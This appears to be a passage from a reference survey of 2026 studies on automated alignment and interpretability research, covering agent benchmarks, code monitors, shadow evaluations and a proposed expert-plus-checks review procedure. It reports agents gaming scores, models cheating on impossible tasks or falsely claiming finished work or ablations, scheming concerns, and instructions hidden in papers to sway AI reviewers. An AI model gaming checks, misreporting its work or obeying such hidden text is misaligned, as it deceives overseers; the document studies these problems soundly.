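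*K2-Horizon* (2026) uses more natural errors. It tests models on finding problems in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and scores them against 717 known issues, most of which come from corrections in later versions. It does not penalise extra reports, which favours models that report more. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the others.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests models' judgment of experimental design by asking them to choose the sounder of two designs, one from a well-regarded machine-learning paper and the other a deliberately flawed version of it. Models could give persuasive reasons even when they chose the flawed design, so a reviewer who relied on the quality of a model's explanation would miss these errors.

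There is less evidence on how well agents come up with hypotheses in open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two research questions from papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers found the agents' candidate hypotheses similar to their own first approaches. The agents also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions set a minimum time for exploring. Matching an expert's first idea is a respectable result, but the distractor words and the comparison of tracing with editing came from people who doubted an idea that others had accepted.

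None of these studies measures whether a model can devise a test that overturns an accepted interpretability result. Asking a current model how the original CCS paper could fail would not be a fair test, because the model has probably read about "Banana" and "Shed", the same memorization problem that Haklay and colleagues found. A fair experiment would use later corrections as the answer key, as *K2-Horizon* does, but would record the models' proposed tests for new interpretability papers before anyone had published a refutation. It would also have to run the proposed tests, since a long list of suspicions will contain a few good ones by chance.

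## Automated alignment research with fixed and open criteria

In both interpretability studies, people told the agents to test their ideas and supplied much of the standard for success. Two larger studies from 2026 looked at alignment research in general, meaning attempts to make models behave as their developers intend. In one, people fixed the tests before the agents started. In the other, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. The first went well and the second did not. The main runs in both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

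### Ten failures with fixed benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour.

| Failure | What the model does | What the held-out benchmark changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | New dataset, with repeated pushback |
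| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | New kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Model acts as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
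| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Another regulation in the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

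People defined success. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public benchmarks already measure, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and chose a target model with room to improve. For each failure, the agents could repeatedly change their methods to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They also knew that a held-out benchmark existed, but not which one. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out benchmark was another part of a benchmark they were already optimizing, which makes it a weaker test of generalization.

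Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

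The baseline is the model's score before the agent's training, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. The best method in one sycophancy run closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the third.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the agents needed several benchmarks. One team of agents, given a single prompt-injection benchmark, closed 70.9% of the gap on it. When the same method was tested on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Only the additional benchmarks showed that the agents had solved the first one without fixing the failure it was supposed to measure.

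### Checks before and after training

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper giving its method's motivation, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system froze this text and reused it word for word when the results arrived, so the agent could not adjust its reasons to fit the outcome. Freezing does not prevent selection, though, because the best of many frozen papers is still chosen after the results are in.

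A monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before each run. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or used training data produced by the agent or a larger model. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the run.

After training, the evaluator tested general ability on 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the original model. With 200 items, each interval can extend about 7 points either side of the score, so a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

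Instruction-following fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's summary says that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which goes further than the evidence. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't establish that it is unchanged. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten is harder to attribute to chance, even though the ten runs started from only five models. Pooling the results across runs would be a routine check.

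A model can look safer simply by refusing more requests. In larger runs that optimized ten safety dimensions at once, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On a model with 32 billion weights, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0, and every submission that scored in between failed the refusal check. People had anticipated this shortcut, so the evaluator only had to apply their test.

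### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they optimized. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose among the methods in the main runs, so it is the most independent test in the study. The selected methods scored better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so a blind spot could affect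 both roles.

Methods with higher benchmark scores did not always do better in the audit. On Petri's deception measure, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard had improved slightly on every benchmark but scored 8.1, so it was less safe than the original model.

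Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. However, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

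The size of the agents' lead also depends on the human proposals used for comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This time the agent optimized the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

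### A single score for weak-to-strong supervision

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also gave agents a fixed criterion. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

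Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. That score comes from one pair of small models and a dataset of chat preferences. The method that scored 0.97 there scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, while the second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and reduced performance on code.

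Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, as they describe in the study's full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Agents sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the task, and the researchers disqualified the cases they detected. Anthropic says it chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

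One of the agents' methods used CCS and scored 0.93. The agent trained a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and chose the reading of its outputs that agreed more often with the weak teacher. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. The score is good evidence that the whole procedure trains a strong student on this dataset, but not that the probe reads what the model knows, which is what an interpretability paper would claim. That claim would still need a test such as adding a distractor.

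### Two questions without a fixed test

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had to choose their own tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the two questions from unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The submissions' authors then graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

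The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. For the second, agents had to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is losing accuracy on new data. Each agent had six days, rented GPUs, web access and $3,000 for model use.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost all the engineering problems themselves. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. Many of their objections concerned tests the agents had chosen. The persona agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. David Africa, an author of the original paper, called this measure "weak and potentially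 circular", since training on such text could make a model use the listed words more often without giving real control of the trait.

The TabPFN agent tested its detector mostly on artificial changes to the data. The detector's AUROC was 0.76 on these changes but only 0.60 on real ones. If someone had fixed a set of real datasets in advance, as Chen and colleagues fixed their benchmarks, the main reported score would have been 0.60.

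Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes from the logs:

- **Judgment of quality.** The agents abandoned promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- **Creative problem-solving.** When results or reviews went against them, they did not redesign the experiment or find another way to frame the question.
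- **Backtracking.** They repeated individual experiments but never restarted a project. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and kept to its negative conclusion, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
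- **Following instructions.** The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

The researchers disagreed about what caused these failures. Some saw a lack of creativity, others an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

They repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the first setup was to blame. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to test on, whereas the first agent had mostly avoided real data. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

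Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development, which could have influenced the study. They plan to repeat such evaluations regularly, and the next round is set to include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. No results from that round appear to have come out by early October 2026.

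The contrast with the study by Chen and colleagues also has more than one explanation. Their agents had to beat an existing model on benchmarks, while the agents here had to satisfy expert reviewers. No such reviewers graded the methods from the August study as research. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same question twice, once with a fixed benchmark and once without.

### When the AI reviewer was right

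While writing, the agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues compared its final reviews with the main criticisms from the original authors.

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Closest point in the agent's final self-review |
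|---|---|---|
| Personas | Unclear what the approach offers over existing ways to steer a model | The paper measures traits but makes no clear claim to control them |
| Personas | Dense, heavily hedged writing | A 40-line block of hedges |
| Personas | Traits look hand-picked | Hand-picked traits, "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | Measure may be circular | A word list may measure topic instead of the trait |
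| Personas | Small training datasets with little justification | Harmless training text makes the lack of harmful behaviour almost true by definition |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not show that none can work | Failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish the claim |
| TabPFN | No original positive contribution | Off-the-shelf method that mostly confirms what was known |
| TabPFN | Unclear paper, insufficient validation | Rival methods rewritten by the agent instead of run from the released code |

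The table has a matching point for each of the eight criticisms, but some matches are loose. For example, the author objected to the small amount of persona training data, while the AI reviewer objected to what the data could show. Because the table compares final reviews, it does not show how early the agent received each criticism. It also does not count objections that only the AI reviewer raised. The AI reviewer listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, which made it harder for the agents to tell which mattered most.

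It is also unclear whether the reviewer can recognize good work. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Running the AI reviewer on the two original papers would be a useful baseline. Another AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this verdict too much weight.

Even so, the agents had access to much of the right criticism and responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest but did not improve the experiments. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, praised its honesty and its documentation of limitations but gave it the lowest possible overall score. Africa wrote that the hedging in the persona paper obscured what the agent had done. A checklist like MechEvalAgent's, which includes whether conclusions match results, could pass a paper with a weak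 experiment if its claims are narrow enough.

### Finding a flaw, testing it and acting on the result

An agent can find a flaw without designing a test of whether it matters, and it can run such a test without acting on the result. The persona agent's choice of traits shows both problems. Its reviewer pointed out that the traits were hand-picked. A suitable test would use randomly chosen traits, or traits from an established scheme in personality psychology, as Africa suggested. The agent had also expanded its set from five traits to ten. Africa said the results did not extend to the larger set, but the agent still built the paper around the original five.

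The TabPFN agent's missing comparison was a routine check that needed even less thought, since the agent could have run the released code for rival methods. Its reviewer noted that the agent had rewritten those methods instead, and Nguyen raised the same point about one of them. The submitted paper still relied on the rewritten version.

Agents did sometimes complete all three steps. After one bad review, the persona agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival steering method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent withdrew the claim but had more trouble deciding what to do next, since a negative result does not show which experiment to run instead.

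In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had done most of the first two steps before the agents began. They suspected that a method might fit only one benchmark, damage general ability or refuse too much, and built a test for each problem. Acting on a result was also easier. After a low score, an agent lost about 30 minutes of training and started the next round in a fresh session with a new proposal, while the persona and TabPFN agents had to give up days of work to start again. The August results are therefore strong evidence that agents can act on a test someone else has designed, but weak evidence that they can find the flaw or design the test. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

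When the interpretability agent Claude Opus 5 searched for a Portuguese feature, it designed the right test itself but did not act on the result.

A reviewer of an agent's paper that includes a self-review should therefore check how the agent responded to each criticism. The reviewer can use the logs to see whether a criticism led to a new experiment or only to added text in the paper. For the hand-picked traits, the reviewer would look for a run with other traits and check whether the paper's main claim changed afterwards.

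## Dividing review between automated checks and people

The automated reviewers in the earlier sections mostly caught the kinds of faults that someone had listed beforehand. This suggests dividing the review of AI-produced interpretability work between a program, which runs a standing list of checks on every report, and an expert, who looks for ways the surviving results could still mislead. The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

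### The standing checks

| Check | Claims it applies to | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Any claim that rests on a computed number | That the code measures what the report describes |
| Fresh data | Claims about inputs beyond those tested | That there is no confounder, since new examples from the same source usually share it |
| Several random seeds | Claims that depend on sampling, or on training a probe or SAE | That a stable result is correct |
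| Shuffled labels | Claims that a method trained on labels reads a property from activations | Which property it reads |
| Random direction of the same length | Claims that adding or removing a direction changes the output | That the direction represents the named concept |
| Simple baseline, such as a classifier that sees only the text | Claims that a method detects or predicts something | That no other simple explanation would work |
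| Randomized model | Claims about what a model has learned | That the explanation of the trained model is right |

The program should rerun the code first, because the other checks reuse it. It also has to compare the code with the report. Tan says research agents sometimes claim to have run ablations, which are tests that disable part of a model, when their code contains none. Rerunning such code would reproduce the reported numbers without revealing the false claim.

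For the shuffled-label check, the program must repeat the agent's whole search. Suppose an agent trains a probe on each of 20 layers and reports the best one. If no layer contains any signal and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the layers are independent. Layers of the same model are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%. The comparison is fair if the program retrains the probes on all 20 layers after every shuffle and records the best score.

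A random direction is a weak baseline. It is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so many directions taken from real activations would probably have a larger effect, whatever they represent. The program can run a harder test by applying the agent's method to shuffled labels and scaling the resulting direction to the same length as the agent's.

Most of these checks take little compute, but the randomized-model check takes a lot for SAEs. If the program can run only a few random copies, it cannot produce a small p-value and should report the scores of the trained and randomized models side by side.

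### From the result to the claim

The expert's part starts from the claim and the results that the checks have confirmed:

1. Write down what the agent measured, on which model and with which data.
2. Write down each further statement that a reader must accept to get from that result to the claim.
3. For each statement, ask what else would produce the same result if the statement were false.
4. Choose a plausible rival explanation that would change the claim, and find a case where the two predict different results.
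5. Write down which outcome would count against the claim, then run the test.

Farquhar and colleagues were doing the third step when they asked what else would make the CCS losses small. The second step would have helped with causal tracing by putting "the model stores the fact here" and "edit the fact here" on separate lines. The fifth step is included because research agents have run the right control and then ignored its result.

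The third step is the hardest, and no procedure guarantees a good answer. The expert can look for anything in the agent's dataset that varies with the label, as length did in the invented truth probe example. She can also look for easier ways to get the same score, such as the single-token features that scored well in random networks.

### An invented claim about honesty

In this invented example, a research agent studying a language model reports that "this direction encodes honesty." The agent asked the model each of 1,000 factual questions twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. It then averaged one layer's activations over the honest answers and subtracted their average over the lies. The resulting direction separates honest answers from lies on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.97. In role-plays where the model gains by lying, adding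 the direction to the activations raised the share of truthful answers from 55% to 78%.

The program runs the standing checks:

- Rerunning the code reproduces both results.
- On 500 new questions, the AUROC is 0.96.
- Five random seeds give 0.95 to 0.98.
- Shuffled labels give 0.50 on average.
- None of 100 random directions changes the share of truthful answers by more than 4 points.
- A classifier that sees only the words of the answers reaches 0.71.
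- Twenty copies of the model with random weights average 0.88, and none reaches 0.97.

The report passes every check because the program requires only that the real result beat each comparison. But an expert should question the 0.88 for the network with random weights. That network has learned nothing about honesty, so something simpler must separate most of the answers. Its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, and the two instructions use different words. The text classifier missed this because the program gave it only the answers. If it had also received the instructions, it could have separated the two groups perfectly.

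The expert writes out the steps to the claim:

| Statement | What else would give the same result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The direction separates honest answers from lies | It detects the instruction to lie | Use lies that nobody told the model to tell |
| It represents honesty rather than truth | It detects false statements, because most of the lies are false | Use questions the model gets wrong, where an honest answer is false and a lie can be true |
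| Adding it makes the model more honest | It makes the model more cautious, so it says fewer false things | Count hedges and refusals |
| The model uses this direction when it is honest | Adding a strong signal changes behaviour that normally depends on other parts of the model | Remove the direction and see whether honesty falls |

For the first test, she collects 200 answers from the role-plays in which the model contradicts a fact that it states correctly when asked directly, and 200 truthful answers. The direction separates them with an AUROC of 0.53. The standard error is about 0.03, so this is indistinguishable from guessing. The report can still make the narrower claim that the direction distinguishes the two instructions and that adding it makes the model more truthful in these role-plays. The expert would still need the hedging test to find out why adding it has this effect.

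A program could have run part of this review. Von Klinski and colleagues had already published datasets that separate truth from other properties, including compliance with an instruction. Reviewers could include these datasets in a longer list of checks for claims about truth and lying, and add the expert's test once someone publishes it.

### How much expert time this takes

The experts who tested MechEvalAgent took 2.2 hours per project on average. At that rate, 100 reports would take 220 hours, or five and a half 40-hour weeks. The average includes human-written projects, which took the longest, so 100 agent-written reports might take less time. However, the experts spent those hours on a fixed checklist and did not invent or build new tests.

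Automated checks also create work for people. MechEvalAgent reported about 118 failures in 30 projects. At that rate, 100 reports would have about 390, and an expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need almost 100 hours. The program should put failures that affect a main claim first and leave out coding errors that the agent later fixed.

Suppose that this reduces the reading to 50 hours, and that the expert spends an hour per report writing out the steps from result to claim. Of the 220 hours, 70 remain for new tests, which is enough for seven tests of 10 hours each across 100 reports. These figures are guesses, but most reports probably will not get a test of their own. Reviewers should give priority to claims that other people will rely on, and choose a few others at random.

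Automated checks can also group reports that share a method. If one agent wrote 30 reports that use the same automatic score to name SAE features, a test of that score is relevant to all 30.

### Who should judge what the checks cannot

*The Story is Not the Science* argues that automated checks raise the minimum quality of review, though passing the checks "does not guarantee high quality". The paper's division of review between automated checks and people works only if people are good at their part.

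In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers call a fuzzy task "hard-to-supervise" when human judgment of it is systematically wrong, which lets errors through review. They are writing about alignment research and the overall safety assessments that developers might build from it, not interpretability review. But they count evidence from inside a model among the inputs to such assessments, and they regard deciding what this evidence implies as a difficult fuzzy judgment.

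They give several reasons why AI-produced errors may be harder to catch than human ones:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, `scheming_test.py`, and so give the test away to the model that is taking it.
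- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Future arguments may be too complex for people to follow.
- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors.

Shared errors matter most when someone combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

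The argument is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but not that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they don't compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research.

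Their argument is still a good reason not to rely on an expert's overall impression of a report. Writing out the steps breaks one hard judgment into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues say this helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question whether that is true in alignment research. It helped in the honesty example because one step became a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them. Review organisers could do this on a small scale by planting known errors in a few of the 100 reports and counting how many the experts miss.

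Others expect models to take over the judgment as well. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Claude Opus, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, but they judged only 10 pairs. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the editors' preference does not show that the AI's criticisms are correct. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper overclaimed. He also describes a critical view that review prompts would lock in the standards of the time they were written. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews may push research towards conventional conclusions. This would be a particular weakness in a reviewer who has to doubt accepted results, as the people who tested CCS and causal tracing did.

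A model can still help with the third step by suggesting rival explanations for each statement, and the expert can choose which to test. She should write her own list first, so that the model's suggestions do not limit what she considers.

### What conferences and laboratories did in 2026

Conferences mostly regulated who writes papers and reviews. The position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) allowed AI in the research but required people to write most of the text. The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. For another 123, they asked for a version history showing the paper before and after AI editing, as evidence of the authors' own work, and they expect such records to become standard. They argued that AI-generated text shifts the work of verification onto reviewers. AI-generated experiments do the same, since someone who submits 100 agent-written reports could create 220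 hours of work for others.

The disclosure rules at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, are more useful for reviewing experiments. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to state whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results, and holds them responsible for what the AI produced. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting. Reviewers can use these statements to decide which steps from result to claim to check most closely.

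Conferences also differed on the use of AI in reviewing. ICML had one group of reviewers who agreed not to use language models and another who could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. One aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* was to keep human assessment central. AAAI, a general AI conference, went further by adding an AI-generated review to two human ones in the first phase of its 2026 conference, and it announced the same arrangement for 2027.

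In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for auditing guidelines developed through continuous collaborative reviewing. One example of review inside a laboratory is the code monitor and fixed tests in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Citing Bowkis and colleagues, the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

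### Objections to a standing list

One objection is that developers will optimize their agents to pass a known list of checks. Some of this would be welcome, since an agent that always passes the rerun check delivers working code. But an agent could also try many analyses and submit whichever one passes. The remaining errors would then be the ones the list cannot detect, as Bowkis and colleagues say of human approval. *The Story is Not the Science* notes that authors have also hidden instructions in papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. Checks that recompute numbers are less exposed to this trick than checks that read the report.

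ICML used a similar trick to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers hid instructions in each submitted PDF that told a language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a dictionary of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, say the measure is easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It still caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. A known check can therefore keep catching careless work, though it's unclear how many careful violators escaped.

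Reviewers can make the checks harder to game by publishing the kinds of check but keeping the data, seeds and baselines secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their held-out benchmarks. They would also need to limit resubmissions, because an agent that learns after each submission whether it passed can gradually fit the hidden data.

Another objection is that readers will take a pass as an endorsement. The medical-probe paper already read too much into a single pass, on shuffled labels. AAAI told its reviewers that the AI reviews at its 2026 conference carried no ratings or recommendations, and its call for 2027 describes AI reviews as "non-decisional". A program for interpretability reports could likewise omit a total score and print next to each pass what it does not show. A busy reviewer may still ignore the warning, so a stronger safeguard is for the expert to write out the steps that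 lead to the claim before seeing the check results. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* similarly requires reviewers who use a language model to also submit their own original assessment.

The remaining objection is that a template raises false alarms when applied to the wrong claim, as the randomization test arguably did for guided backpropagation on digit images. A claim about a network's architecture should hold even with random weights, so a randomized model would also be the wrong comparison there. Even suitable checks produce false alarms. If each of the seven checks has an independent 5% chance of failing a sound report, about 30% of sound reports (1 − 0.95⁷) will fail at least one.

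A check's settings can greatly change how many papers it flags. NeurIPS used an AI-text detector that scores a paper by the share of its passages that look AI-generated. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the position papers scored 90% or more, but with passages of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. The chairs chose the shorter passages. However, in a trial on ten papers written by ChatGPT, only seven scored above the 90% mark with that setting, compared with all ten with the longer passages.

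The program should therefore be able to return "not applicable" with a reason, and a failure should prompt a question to the author before it counts against the report. ICML's organisers had a person inspect every flagged review before acting on it. For an interpretability report, an expert would similarly confirm that the check suits the claim, which takes far less time than inventing a new test.
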